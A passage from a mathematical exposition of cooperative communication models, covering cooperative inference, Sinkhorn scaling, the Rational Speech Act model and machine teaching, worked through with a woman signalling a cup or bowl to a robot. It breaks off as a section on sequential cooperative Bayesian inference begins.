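In machine teaching, the teacher assumes a literal learner and always sends the data set that makes the right hypothesis most probable. With all six data sets, each threshold has a teaching set, and TI is 1. With only the first three, the learner picks the right threshold with probabilities 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the three thresholds, and TI falls to 0.611.

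The full fixed point reverses the order. The first three data sets form a triangular table, so CI is 1. The teacher has better data for the other two thresholds, so "0 negative, 3 positive" comes to mean a threshold of 3. Adding the other three data sets lowers CI to 0.734, even though the teacher now has an unambiguous data set for every threshold, because the uniform data prior forces her to use the three ambiguous ones half the time. Before treating CI as a measure of how teachable a set of hypotheses is, a modeller should remove data that no sensible teacher would send, or give them a low prior.

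Yang and colleagues also define an expected teaching dimension, the average size of the data set among successful exchanges. It stays finite even when some hypotheses have no teaching set. But because it excludes failed exchanges, it can be low for a pair who often fail, so it is informative only alongside TI.

A more recent idea in learning theory is non-clashing teaching, in which the teacher assigns examples to each hypothesis in advance. As *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) defines it, for any two hypotheses, at least one example assigned to one of them must contradict the other. If each hypothesis gets one datum, this rules out only loops of two arrows, whereas a triangular table has no loops of any length. For example, both codes in the table [1 1 0; 0 1 1; 1 0 1] are non-clashing. Either would work perfectly if the pair had agreed on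 it, but nothing in M favors one over the other, and CI is 1/2. It is still not known how much data non-clashing teaching requires. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) studies the conjecture that the number of examples per hypothesis never has to exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of hypotheses is.

### Choosing a noise model

Yang and colleagues propose CI as a criterion for choosing statistical models that people can explain by example. They test this on a small regression problem in which the teacher wants to convey whether a straight line or a parabola describes some data. The data consist of two measurements at each of x = −1, 0 and 1. The values are a and −a at x = −1 and x = 1, and Δ + a and Δ − a at x = 0, so Δ is the strength of the signal and a is the scatter. The teacher can show either all six points or only the four at x = −1 and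 x = 0. Each entry of M is the likelihood of one of these data sets under the best-fitting line or parabola.

Four points at two values of x fit a line as well as they fit a parabola, so the first row of M has two equal entries. If v is the likelihood of all six points under the best line and w their likelihood under the best parabola, the table is

M = [u u; v w]

and its cross ratio is w/v. If v is zero, M has the same pattern as the cup and bowl table. The larger data set then means the parabola, and the smaller one comes to mean the line.

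With normally distributed errors of unit variance, v is never zero. The best line is horizontal at a height of Δ/3, and comparing the squared errors gives a cross ratio of exp(2Δ²/3), whatever the scatter. CI is therefore about 0.51 at Δ = 1, 0.67 at Δ = 2, 0.91 at Δ = 3 and 0.99 at Δ = 4. It never reaches 1 with normal errors or with errors from a distribution with fatter tails.

The third noise model has bounded support. With unit variance, it rules out errors of √5 ≈ 2.24 or more. The parabola fits all six points if a is below √5, while a line fails if the points span at least 2√5 from top to bottom. CI is therefore 1 whenever

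√5 − Δ/2 ≤ a < √5

For every positive Δ, some scatter a satisfies this condition, as Yang and colleagues report. The range of suitable values is narrow when the signal is weak. At Δ = 0.1, a must lie between about 2.19 and 2.24. The scatter then almost fills the space the noise model allows, and the slight extra height of the middle pair raises the line above the limit.

In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues write that they know of no principled reason against giving some outcomes zero probability, and that doing so is desirable in models meant to be explained through examples. In practice, though, a single measurement error beyond the limit would rule out the true hypothesis. Normal noise avoids this risk and lowers the pair's CI very little once the signal is strong, with a CI of 0.99 at Δ = 4.

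## One step of reasoning or the full fixed point

In most models of cooperative communication, the teacher reasons about a literal learner, the learner may reason about that teacher, and the calculation stops there, long before the fixed point. Wang and colleagues argued in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that these short models and the fully recursive ones belong to the same family, in which each model scales a table built from M. The models differ mainly in the number of steps, the greediness λ, and whether an agent chooses at random in proportion to the result or always takes the best option.

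| Model | Subject | Scaling steps | λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning | Teachers who pick examples | Until convergence | Fitted to data | Probabilistic |
| Cooperative inference | The two Bayesian equations | Until convergence | 1 | Probabilistic |
| Bayesian teaching | Teachers who send data in proportion to a literal learner's belief in the right hypothesis | 1 | 1 | Probabilistic |
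| Machine teaching | Training data for a learning algorithm | 1 | None | Deterministic |
| Naive utility calculus | How people infer what others want from the costs and rewards of their actions | 1 | 1 | Probabilistic |
| Rational Speech Act (RSA) model | Speakers and listeners | 1–2 | Fitted to data | Probabilistic |
| Robot value alignment | People who show a robot its objective | 1 | Fitted to data | Deterministic |

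The λ in the first row conflicts with the paper's text, which gives λ = 1 for both fully recursive models. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths used an exponent of 1 throughout, so the text is more likely to be correct. Wang and colleagues call the five shorter models approximations to the transport plan and write that in many cases they are far from optimal. The term "approximation" is misleading for machine teaching, and for RSA the relationship to the transport plan holds only for the first steps.

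### Machine teaching

In machine teaching, a teacher knows what a learning algorithm should learn and looks for the training data that will teach it with the least effort. The algorithm does not account for the data having been chosen by a teacher. If it is Bayesian and has the literal learning plan L₀, the best datum for teaching h minimizes −log L₀(h|d) + S(d). This is the teacher's cost from the transport problem, with a literal learner in place of the cooperative one. When S(d) is the same for all data, the teacher picks the datum with the largest entry in each column of L₀.

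Suppose L₀ = [0.5 0.5 0; 0.4 0.3 0.3; 0 0.2 0.8]. The largest entries of the first two columns are both in the first row, so the machine teacher sends datum 1 for both hypotheses 1 and 2 and never uses datum 2. Wang and colleagues object to deterministic one-step methods because many hypotheses could end up sharing a datum in a large problem. With uniform priors and a large λ, the transport plan instead follows the positive diagonal with the largest product, which here is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. This gives a perfect code, with datum 2 assigned to hypothesis 1, datum 1 to hypothesis 2 and datum 3 to hypothesis 3.

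But a code works only if the learner knows it. With the literal learner, the machine teacher succeeds 60% of the time on average, while a teacher using the code would succeed only 57% of the time. Machine teaching sends the best datum for each hypothesis, which is the optimal policy when the learner's plan does not respond to the teacher. It falls short of the transport plan only when the learner can reason about the teacher.

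### The Rational Speech Act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed RSA in 2012 to explain how listeners get more from an utterance than its literal meaning. The speaker is the teacher, the listener is the learner, and the utterances are the data. The model starts from a lexicon, which *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) defines as a score from 0 to 1 for how well each utterance describes each meaning. The lexicon is M. With ∝ for "proportional to", the steps are

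L₀(h|d) ∝ M(d,h) c(h)

T_k(d|h) ∝ [L_{k−1}(h|d) exp(−S(d))]^α

L_k(h|d) ∝ T_k(d|h) c(h)

L₀ is a literal listener, T₁ a speaker who responds to that listener, and L₁ a listener who responds to T₁. Many applications stop at L₁. The term S(d) makes long or awkward utterances less attractive to the speaker, and α controls how strongly the speaker prefers the best utterance.

The first speaker fits the transport scheme. Her rule is the column step for the table exp(−λC) with λ = α, where C is the teacher's cost. (Wang and colleagues print λ = −α in their supplement, a sign slip.) The first listener fits too, because Bayes' rule is a row step with no exponent. The two models separate when a second speaker responds to L₁, because RSA then applies α again, as the pedagogical model of Shafto and colleagues does. After k speaker steps, a cross ratio κ of M has become

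κ^(α^k)

In the transport plan, it is κ^λ after any number of steps. The table covers the graded gestures, where κ = 6, with uniform priors and no expense. It gives the probability that the woman makes the short reach for the cup and the long reach for the bowl.

| Speaker step | Transport plan, λ = 2 | RSA, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.877 and 0.835 | 0.877 and 0.835 |
| 2 | 0.867 and 0.846 | 0.977 and 0.968 |
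| Limit | 0.857 and 0.857 | 1 and 1 |

Even a small deviation from α = 1 compounds over repeated steps. After ten speaker steps, the cross ratio reaches about 66,000 with α = 1.2 and falls to 1.9 with α = 0.9. So in general, RSA's fixed points match the transport plan only when α = 1.

The expense S(d) also behaves differently. In the transport problem it enters once and the next row step cancels it, whereas RSA speakers apply it at every step. At α = 1 the speaker's rule becomes the teacher's equation from the first section, with a data prior r(d) proportional to exp(−S(d)), so the expense determines how often each d is used overall at the fixed point. If S is log 3 higher for the long reach than for the short one, then r = (3/4, 1/4), and at the fixed point the woman makes the long reach exactly a quarter of the time.

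### What each recursion improves

Many researchers assumed that deeper RSA reasoning always makes communication better, because every speaker favours utterances with a high utility, log L(h|d) − S(d). Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, showed that this is false. What never falls from one step to the next is

G = H(d|h) + α × (expected utility)

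where H(d|h) is the average entropy of the speaker's choice once she knows what she means. If one holds the listener fixed and sets the derivative of G with respect to T to zero, RSA's speaker rule comes out. If one holds the speaker fixed, only the utility depends on L, and the Bayesian listener maximizes it. Listener steps therefore never lower expected utility, but a speaker step can, because the speaker may give up some utility for more randomness. In a simulation with three meanings and three utterances, expected utility rose with depth at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9.

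Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret the entropy term as saved effort, since they assume that choosing words precisely is hard work. They also proved that the optimum changes at α = 1 when there are equally many utterances and meanings, the prior is uniform, there is no expense, and M has no zeros. Under these conditions, a perfect code maximizes G when α is at least 1, and uninformative speech maximizes it when α is at most 1.

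At exactly 1 the two tie, and the tables from the first section show why. Let A(d,h) = r(d) L(h|d) and B(d,h) = c(h) T(d|h), with r(d) proportional to exp(−S(d)). Substituting these into G at α = 1 gives

G = −KL(B‖A) + constant

Each step brings the speaker's and the listener's joint tables closer together, and G reaches its maximum when they agree. They agree in every joint plan, whether it is a perfect code or pure noise, so G is the same for all of these plans, and the starting table M determines which one is reached. The transport objective distinguishes between the plans because it measures their distance from M. Zaslavsky and colleagues made a similar distinction when they noted that the transport account covers only one iteration of RSA, except when α = 1.

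They also proposed a variant, RD-RSA, that minimizes the information in the utterances minus α times the expected utility. This changes one thing in the speaker's rule, which now includes a factor for how often the previous speaker used each utterance overall:

T_k(d|h) ∝ T_{k−1}(d) [L_{k−1}(h|d) exp(−S(d))]^α

When no utterance is penalized, the original RSA objective equals the RD-RSA objective plus a bonus for using all utterances equally often. This bonus is equivalent to the uniform data prior. Zaslavsky and colleagues showed its effect by adding a word like "friend", which fits every person in a scene. At α = 0.5, the RSA speaker spreads her choices over nearly all the words, while the RD-RSA speaker uses only "friend". At α = 1, again without utterance penalties, the RD-RSA recursion stops after one step, because multiplying the listener's plan by the speaker's actual word frequencies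 gives back the speaker's plan. This agrees with the earlier finding that at λ = 1 the data prior accounts for everything that mutual reasoning adds to M.

### Apples and number words

The transport paper tests its claims on an experiment that Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller published in 2013. Three apples lie on a table, and each is red or green. Someone sees them and says, for example, "Some of the apples are red", and participants bet on how many are red. The data are the words "none", "some" and "all", the hypotheses are the possible numbers of red apples, 0 to 3, and M = [1 0 0 0; 0 1 1 1; 0 0 0 1]. Taken literally, "some" is true even if all three are red, but listeners usually understand it as "not all".

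Wang and colleagues assumed that each apple has the same probability of being red, the base rate. They fitted both models to the bets, which they read off a published graph. The fitted base rate was 0.62 for the one-step model, with λ = 3.4, and 0.82 for the transport model. λ has no effect on the transport model because M contains only zeros and ones, so raising its entries to a power leaves them unchanged. Both models reproduce the inference from "some" to "not all".

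One reviewer of Wang and colleagues thought the comparison showed that the full plan fit better. Wang and colleagues claim only that both models capture the inference, and the data hardly support a stronger claim. Both models assign probability 1 to a single answer after "none" and "all", so only the bets after "some" can distinguish them, and those bets provide two independent numbers. The one-step model has two adjustable parameters to match them. The ratio of bets on two apples to bets on one determines the base rate, and the bets on three determine λ.

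The two fitted models predict different bets after "some". In either model, the odds of two red apples against one are b/(1−b), where b is the base rate. These odds are 1.6 to one in the one-step fit and 4.6 to one in the transport fit, so the participants' bets can't be close to both. The fits also imply different expectations before anyone speaks, with the probability that all three apples are red being 0.24 in the one-step fit and 0.55 in the transport fit. Asking participants what they expected beforehand would separate the models better than comparing how well they fit.

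The data prior also matters. If it is uniform, the transport model has no joint plan, because the speaker would have to say "none" a third of the time, but at a base rate of 0.82 fewer than one case in a hundred has no red apples. The learning plan still converges, and under it "some" means one, two or three red apples with probabilities 0.16, 0.73 and 0.11. The one-step listener assigns about 0.38 to one, 0.62 to two and less than 0.01 to three.

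The number-word example in the previous section is a simulation with uniform priors and λ = 1, in which the full plan is the identity, with a CI of 1, and the one-step plan reaches 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider the full plan more consistent with human behaviour, since people take "two" to mean exactly two. But the one-step model used λ = 3.4 for the apples and λ = 1 here. With λ = 3.4, a one-step speaker and the listener who responds to her reach a CI of 0.74, and a second round of RSA reasoning raises it to 0.99. Many linguists also think that "two" literally means exactly two. If they are right, M is the identity from the start and the example involves no reasoning about anyone else.

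Wang and colleagues make the same argument about names of different generality. "Dalmatian" fits only dalmatians, while "dog" fits dalmatians and other dogs, so the table has the same pattern as the one for the cup and the bowl. Full recursion with uniform priors turns it into a perfect code, in which nobody would call a dalmatian a dog. People often do, which suggests either that they stop reasoning earlier or that the uniform priors are wrong.

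### How many steps people take

A better test uses a task where each further step of reasoning changes the answer. In an online experiment by Adam Vogel and colleagues (2014), participants saw three objects with features in this pattern: one has a mustache, one has glasses and a mustache, and one has a hat and glasses. They received a one-word description and had to pick the object. With the words "mustache", "glasses" and "hat" as rows and the objects in the order given, M = [1 1 0; 0 1 1; 0 0 1]. A literal listener who hears "glasses" is undecided between the second and third objects. At α = 1, a listener who reasons about a one-step speaker chooses the second with probability 0.6, because the speaker could have said "hat" for the third. At the fixed point this probability rises to 1, because M is triangular.

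Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the participants' choices with the predictions at each depth. The fit of RSA improved over the first few iterations and then got worse. Its best fit was at depth 1 with α = 0.9, where the correlation was 0.98. RD-RSA fit almost as well, with a correlation of 0.97 at depth 5 and α = 1.2. Participants evidently didn't behave as the full fixed point predicts. The number of steps they took depends on the model, and the correlations provide little evidence about it, because the lexicon already sets four of the nine entries in the listener's table to zero and every model gets those right.

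Depth and α are also hard to tell apart. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) warns that the two trade off, so data often can't identify either. The formula κ^(α^k) shows why. One speaker step at α = 4 and two at α = 2 both raise the cross ratio to the fourth power, and for the graded gestures the resulting speaker plans differ by less than 0.006 in every entry. An experimenter would need several thousand gestures to distinguish them. Zaslavsky and colleagues reject the idea of a trade-off, and they are right in the long run, since α determines where the recursion is heading and depth determines only how far it gets. When α is below 1, adding depth even has the opposite effect to raising α. But the problem remains over the one or two steps that experimenters usually fit.

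Pooling participants also hides differences in how far each person reasons. If four people in five were literal listeners and the fifth reasoned all the way to the fixed point, the group would choose the second object after "glasses" 60% of the time, the same rate as if everyone had reasoned about a one-step speaker.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, therefore estimated depth separately for different groups of players. They used 46,994 rounds from 948 games in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to click on it. In their model, each player draws a number of RSA steps from a distribution inferred from that player's behaviour. The speaker chooses words in proportion to the listener's probability of picking the right colour, with no exponent and no penalty on utterances. This is the first section's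 alternating calculation with a uniform data prior, stopped early. They sorted the pairs of players into six groups by how often they won, and the rounds into three levels of difficulty by how similar the colours were.

They also tested the approach on mazes and chess, and report that across the three tasks it predicted behaviour at least as well as models that add noise to optimal choices. The inferred depth varied with the player's skill, the partner's skill and the task's difficulty. They cite earlier work by Michael Franke and Judith Degen as evidence that people reason about their partners selectively and to different degrees. A single depth for everyone, whether one step or infinitely many, is therefore probably wrong. The absolute depths are less reliable, because the literal listener in the colour game is a neural network fitted to the same human games. If speakers in those games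 already adapted their words to the other colours on the screen, the network's "literal" meanings can include some of that reasoning, which would make the estimated depth too low.

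## When teacher and learner start from different priors or matrices

Until now, both agents have scaled the same table to the same priors, but real pairs rarely agree so exactly. The woman may want cups and bowls equally often, while the robot, which has worked in other households, expects more requests for cups. They may also disagree about how well a gesture fits an object. Each agent then computes a fixed point from its own M, r and c, unaware of the difference. The woman acts on the teaching plan T from her fixed point, and the robot acts on the learning plan L from its own. The Transmission Index still measures their success, since it can be computed for any pair of plans.

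### A mismatched prior

Take the graded gestures, M = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6], with a uniform data prior that both agents accept. The woman assumes c = (0.5, 0.5), so her teaching plan is T = [0.710 0.290; 0.290 0.710], as before. The robot holds c = (0.6, 0.4). Its joint plan is [0.4 0.1; 0.2 0.3], which has the required sums and the cross ratio (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 6. Dividing the rows by their sums gives L = [0.8 0.2; 0.4 0.6]. The chances of success are

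cup: 0.710 × 0.8 + 0.290 × 0.4 = 0.684

bowl: 0.290 × 0.2 + 0.710 × 0.6 = 0.484

The average is 0.584, compared with 0.588 when both assume uniform priors. But the woman now gets the bowl less than half the time, down from 59%. The average hardly changes because the robot's bias towards cups helps with the cup almost exactly as much as it hurts with the bowl.

Disagreement can even help slightly. If the woman actually wants the cup 60% of the time, this mismatched pair succeeds in 60.4% of requests, compared with 60.0% for a pair who both hold the correct prior. The better-informed woman has to make the long reach half the time to meet her quota, so she uses it for more of her cup requests than the woman with the wrong prior, who makes the long reach only 46% of the time.

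The same disagreement lowers the success rate more when the code is sharper. At λ = 4, a pair with uniform priors succeeds 95% of the time, and the mismatched pair 88%. As λ grows further, the two figures approach 100% and 90%. The gap levels off at 10 points because, in that limit, the robot reads every short reach correctly and misreads one long reach in five.

### Continuity and smoothness

Wang and colleagues proved that the joint plan is a continuous function of M, r and c wherever joint plans exist, so if the robot's table and priors approach the woman's, its joint plan approaches hers. Their proof changes the priors slightly, then uses a theorem Sinkhorn published in 1972. That theorem covers only changes in M, but here the required sums change too, so the step needs a further argument.

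The uniqueness of the joint plan can be used to prove that the plan depends continuously on the table and the priors. Suppose a sequence of tables M₁, M₂, … and their priors converge to M, r and c, while their joint plans P₁, P₂, … approach some table Q. Let P be the joint plan for M, r and c. Both P and Q have row sums r and column sums c, so moving Pₖ a small distance in the direction P − Q leaves its sums unchanged. The move can't lower the divergence from Mₖ, because Pₖ minimizes it. In the limit, moving from Q towards P can't lower the divergence from M either. Since the divergence is convex and P is its only minimum, Q must equal P. The argument also holds when the tables contain zeros. Q can't have positive probability where M has a zero, or a zero where P has positive probability, because the move would then lower the divergence from Mₖ for large k.

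The condition that joint plans exist matters because a small change in the priors can violate it. For the cup and the bowl, uniform priors only just satisfy the existence condition, so a robot with c = (0.51, 0.49) has no joint plan, although its learning plan is still the perfect code.

A stronger result holds if the zeros of M stay where they are and none of its other entries vanishes in the limit. The joint plan then has derivatives of every order with respect to the non-zero entries of M and the priors. Under these conditions, finite numbers a(d) and b(h) exist such that

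P(d,h) = exp[a(d) + b(h)] × M(d,h)^λ

and they solve the equations that set each row sum to r(d) and each column sum to c(h). Adding a constant to every a(d) and subtracting it from every b(h) changes nothing, so we can fix the last b(h) at zero and drop the last equation. The remaining equations are smooth. By the implicit function theorem, their solution is then a smooth function of M, r and c, provided that the matrix of their derivatives with respect to a and b is invertible. With the last row and column removed, this matrix is

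H = [diag(r) P; Pᵀ diag(c)]

Multiplying this matrix on both sides by a vector of changes x(d) and y(h) gives Σ P(d,h) [x(d) + y(h)]², which is zero only if x(d) = −y(h) wherever P is positive. If the non-zero entries of P link all the data and hypotheses, every y(h) must then equal the last one, which is zero. All the changes are therefore zero, so the matrix is invertible. Wang and colleagues assume this uniqueness without proof. It fails if the table splits into blocks, but fixing one b(h) in each block repairs the proof.

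Under uniform priors, the entries of a square table that lie on no positive diagonal vanish in the limit. Wang and colleagues therefore concluded in their 2018 paper that agents can disagree about these entries by any amount without affecting the result. In the cup and bowl table, the woman may score the fit between the short reach and the bowl at 1 while the robot scores it at 10, and both still arrive at the perfect code. If they stop early, the disagreement can still affect the result. After one row step, a robot with a score of 10 takes a short reach to mean the bowl with probability 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a robot with a score of 1. After three rounds, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.17.

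### How much a disagreement can cost

Continuity doesn't limit how fast the plan changes. If the agents share their priors and the positions of their zeros, a limit follows from the formula for P. Suppose every non-zero entry of the robot's table M′ is within a factor of e^δ of the woman's, and let P′ be the robot's joint plan. Both plans have the same sums, so the scaling factors cancel from the following expression:

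KL(P‖P′) + KL(P′‖P) = λ Σ [P(d,h) − P′(d,h)] × log [M(d,h)/M′(d,h)]

Let D be the total absolute difference between the two plans. The right side is at most λδD. Each divergence on the left is at least D²/2, by the inequality that also appears in the proofs about speed. Therefore

D ≤ λδ

The overall chance of success, weighted by c, then differs by at most λδ/2 from what it would be if the robot used the woman's table. If the agents' entries differ by up to 10%, δ is 0.095, and at λ = 1 the difference is below five percentage points, however large the table is. At λ = 10 the bound is 48 points, which does not rule out a large drop in success.

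Wang and colleagues note that agents who estimate their common ground from experience will settle on stable plans as their samples grow. The bound indicates how quickly this happens. An entry estimated from 400 observations is typically off by about 5%. But a combination that occurs once in ten thousand trials will probably be missing from the record, and an agent who therefore sets its probability to zero is off by an infinite factor.

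The bound then gives no protection. Suppose the woman's table is [1 1; 0 1] and the robot's is [1 1; ε 1], with uniform priors. The robot's cross ratio is 1/ε, so the diagonal entries of its learning plan are

p = 1/(1 + √ε)

As the first section showed, ε = 0.01 lowers p from 1 to 0.91, and the pair's success falls with it. The change in p is about nine times the change in M. This ratio rises to 99 with ε = 0.0001 and to 999 with ε = 0.000001. A function is Lipschitz if the change in its output never exceeds some fixed multiple of the change in its input. Sinkhorn scaling is continuous here, but no fixed multiple bounds the change in p. Wang and colleagues state that Sinkhorn scaling isn't Lipschitz in general and credit Yue Yu with counterexamples.

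Larger tables can be even more sensitive. Suppose each of n data fits its own hypothesis and the next one, except the last, which fits only its own. This table is triangular, so the woman has a perfect code. If the last datum also fits the first hypothesis to degree ε in the robot's table, that table has two positive diagonals, with products 1 and ε. In the robot's limit, the entries that correspond to the woman's code then fall to 1/(1 + ε^(1/n)). With ten data, an ε of one in a million reduces the pair's success from 1 to 0.80.

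A new entry changes the limit less when M has total support and doesn't split into blocks. The scaling factors are then finite, and at λ = 1 the implicit-function argument works even for an entry that starts at zero. The 2018 paper gives the example [1 1 0; 0 1 1; 1 0 1]. Raising the zero in the top right corner to 0.1 changes the entries of the limit by at most 0.044, and raising it to 0.5 changes them by at most 0.155. Adding 0.5 to the top left entry, which is already 1, changes them by only 0.034. Wang and colleagues also show that if two limits are within ε of each other, every table with total support that scales to the first is within a constant times ε of a table that scales to the second.

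The size of an entry in M is a poor guide to its importance, because scaling can make an entry that looks negligible dominate the joint plan. Kun He constructed positive n × n tables in which scaling multiplies some entries of the row-normalized table by 1 + 2ⁿ/3, or about 5.6 million for n = 24. If a table passes the spectral test from the section on speed, no entry grows by a factor of more than a constant times a fixed power of n, where the constant and the power depend on the margin by which the table passes.

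Recent work on entropic transport in general also restricts the cost function. *Quantitative Stability of Regularized Optimal Transport and Convergence of Sinkhorn's Algorithm* (2021) bounds the distance between two optimal plans by a constant times a power of the distance between their priors. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of transporting one distribution onto another. If the power is below 1, the bound allows small changes in the priors to produce proportionally larger changes in the plan, as a square root would. *Stability of Entropic Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges* (2021) treats continuous spaces, where stability requires a continuous cost function. In a finite table, every finite cost function is continuous, so only infinite costs, which correspond to the zeros of M, can violate this requirement.

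*Scaling limit of Sinkhorn-rescaled Random Matrices via Stability of Static Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) proves stability under changes in M itself when costs are bounded, and uses a small matrix to show that this condition is necessary. Duan, Lyu and Powell (2026), in *Poisson contingency tables, Gibbs permutations, and entropic optimal transport*, allow M and the priors to change together. They require the ratio of M to the table r(d) c(h) to stay between fixed positive limits, which again excludes zeros and entries close to zero. González-Sanz and Nutz (2026), in *Stability of Quadratically Regularized Optimal Transport*, replace entropy with a quadratic penalty, which produces plans with many exact zeros, and prove Lipschitz bounds for it.

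### Greedy plans

As λ grows, the joint plan of a square table with uniform priors concentrates on the positive diagonals with the largest product, which Wang and colleagues call leading diagonals. Raising all entries to the power λ shrinks the ratio of any smaller diagonal product to the largest one toward zero, and scaling preserves this ratio, so entries that lie on no leading diagonal vanish. If there is only one leading diagonal, the limit is a perfect code. Two agents who disagree about which diagonal is leading end up with different codes, and if these codes share no entry, the pair's success falls to zero.

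Suppose the true table is [1 1; 1 1], where the two diagonals tie. The woman overestimates the top left entry by 2%, and the robot overestimates the top right entry by 2%. At λ = 1 these errors make no noticeable difference, because the gestures are useless anyway. At λ = 100 the pair succeeds 40% of the time, while two agents with the woman's table would succeed 60% of the time. At λ = 400 those rates become 4% and 96%. The supplement to the 2019 paper plots a similar case, in which two tables that differ from a common one by 2% lead to entirely different plans. At infinite λ, the plan is no longer a continuous function of M.

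Wang and colleagues conclude from this that a large λ amplifies deviations in common ground. That is true near a tie, but elsewhere a large λ can suppress them. In a two-by-two table with uniform priors and cross ratio θ, we have p/(1−p) = θ^(λ/2), so the sensitivity of p to log θ is

λ p(1−p)/2

At a tie, p is 1/2 and the sensitivity is λ/8, which grows without limit as λ increases. For the graded gestures, where θ = 6, the sensitivity is 0.103 at λ = 1, 0.122 at λ = 2, 0.053 at λ = 4 and 0.003 at λ = 8. Once the agents clearly favor one code, small errors in M no longer affect which code they use.

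A three-by-three example from the same supplement shows both effects if we vary the size of the error. The teacher's table is [1 5 0; 0 1 6; 0 0 1], which is triangular, so her plan is the identity for every λ. The learner mistakenly puts 0.1 in the bottom left corner. This creates a second positive diagonal with the product 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, while the main diagonal has the product 1. If q is the value of the main diagonal's entries in the learner's limit, the entries on the second diagonal are 1 − q, and the cross ratio gives

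[q/(1−q)]³ = (1/3)^λ

The teacher follows the main diagonal, so q is also the pair's chance of success. The last column of the table gives the results for an error of 0.01 instead, which makes the second diagonal's product only 0.3.

| λ | Success with an error of 0.1 | Success with an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

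The supplement gives 0.25 for λ = 2, but that is the value for λ = 3. With the larger error, the false diagonal has more weight than the true one, and a greedier learner relies on it more. The true diagonal has more weight when the error is smaller, so greediness recovers most of the lost success. The change occurs at an error of 1/30, where the diagonals have equal weight and success is 1/2 for every λ.

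The supplement also claims that at λ = 1, the success of two agents with different tables can't fall below one divided by the number of positive diagonals. In the example, the learner's table has two positive diagonals and the teacher's has one, so the bound would be 1/2 or 1, but the pair's success is 0.41. The earlier proof of the bound assumes that both agents have the same plan.

### Simulations with random tables

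Wang and colleagues used random tables to compare full plans with one-step plans when one agent's table is wrong. They drew the tables and the hypothesis priors from a distribution that puts most of the weight on a few entries, because sparse tables tend to be more sensitive. The data prior was uniform, λ was 1, and each plotted point is the average of a million samples. They disturbed a table by picking 3% of its entries at random and increasing each by a fraction of the table's largest entry.

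The first test used 100-by-100 tables, and the increase ranged from nothing to the full size of the largest entry. As it grew, one-step plans became less successful relative to full plans. The second test kept the increase at its maximum and varied the table size from 25 by 25 to 400 by 400. Full plans did better more often as the tables got larger, and the disturbance widened their advantage. They also changed considerably less than one-step plans when the table changed. Tables with 50 columns and between 10 and 200 rows gave similar results.

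Although it changed only 3% of the entries, this disturbance was severe. In such sparse tables, the largest entry is many times the average, so adding that value to 3% of the entries typically at least doubles the table's total weight. The tests therefore favour full recursion when teacher and learner disagree severely. They do not cover agents who choose the best option, as in machine teaching, instead of drawing from their plans.

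To test errors in the hypothesis prior, the group changed 7% of the prior's entries by 15% of its largest entry. They found that both kinds of plan were much more sensitive to errors in M than to errors in the prior. This is at least partly because the errors in M were larger, with increases of up to the full size of M's largest entry.

To study greediness, Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 40 using 50-by-50 tables. They disturbed tables by increasing 30% of the entries by 30% of the largest entry. The gap in success between undisturbed and disturbed pairs widened as λ grew, and success fell more in tables with nearly equal entries than in more uneven ones. This fits the analysis of ties, because nearly equal entries produce many diagonals with nearly equal products, and a modest error can change which product is largest.

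### Correcting a plan with gradients

An agent who finds out how its partner's table or priors differ from its own can update its plan without starting again. The derivatives from the smoothness theorem give a linear estimate of the new joint plan. For small changes Δr and Δc in the priors, solve

H (x, y) = (Δr, Δc)

for x(d) and y(h), with the last y(h) fixed at zero and the last equation dropped. Then add P(d,h) × [x(d) + y(h)] to each entry of the plan. For a change ΔM in the table, first compute G(d,h) = λ P(d,h) ΔM(d,h)/M(d,h). Solve the same equations with the row and column sums of G on the right, and add G(d,h) − P(d,h) × [x(d) + y(h)] to each entry. The subtraction restores the required sums.

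The supplement's formula for the priors has the wrong sign, so it implies that raising r(d) lowers the total of row d. Its formula for changes in M is correct.

Suppose the woman learns that the robot holds c = (0.6, 0.4). At λ = 1, the linear correction changes her joint plan from [0.355 0.145; 0.145 0.355] to [0.405 0.095; 0.195 0.305]. The robot's actual plan is [0.4 0.1; 0.2 0.3], so the total absolute error falls from 0.20 to 0.02. At λ = 4, the correction fails because it subtracts 0.05 from the entry for the short reach and the bowl, which starts at 0.014, and so produces a negative probability. The correction is accurate only when the changes are small compared with the plan's entries, and sharp codes contain small entries.

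Wang and colleagues tested the correction on 100,000 random tables with 50 rows and between 2 and 200 columns, using λ = 1 and uniform priors. They compared three estimates of the new plan: the old plan, the linear correction, and one step of scaling on the new table. In the first test, they moved 10% of a row's probability from the second row to the first, and the correction helped only modestly. In the second, they increased 3% of the entries of M by half the largest entry, and the correction came very close to the new plan.

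Their comparison omits the obvious alternative of resuming Sinkhorn scaling from the old plan. In the woman's case, a column step, a row step and another column step bring the total error down to 0.014, which is better than the linear correction, and the entries can never become negative. Resuming also takes less computation in larger tables. With 50 data and 50 hypotheses, solving for x and y directly takes about as much arithmetic as dozens of rounds of scaling, although an agent who expects several small corrections can reuse most of that work. If M has changed too, the agent first multiplies each entry of the old plan by the ratio of the new entry of M to the old one, raised to the power λ. This fails if a zero in M has become positive, because the old plan also has a zero there and multiplication can't remove it. The agent then has to start again from the new table.

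## Teaching over several rounds

With the graded gestures, the robot is right only 59% of the time after one reach, so the woman may want to make another. By then the robot is no longer undecided, so repeating the original plans would ignore what the pair already know. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, teacher and learner therefore solve the problem again in every round, keeping M and the data prior r but replacing the hypothesis prior c with the learner's latest belief.

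### The sequential algorithm

Let c₀ be the learner's initial belief and c_k its belief after k data. In round k:

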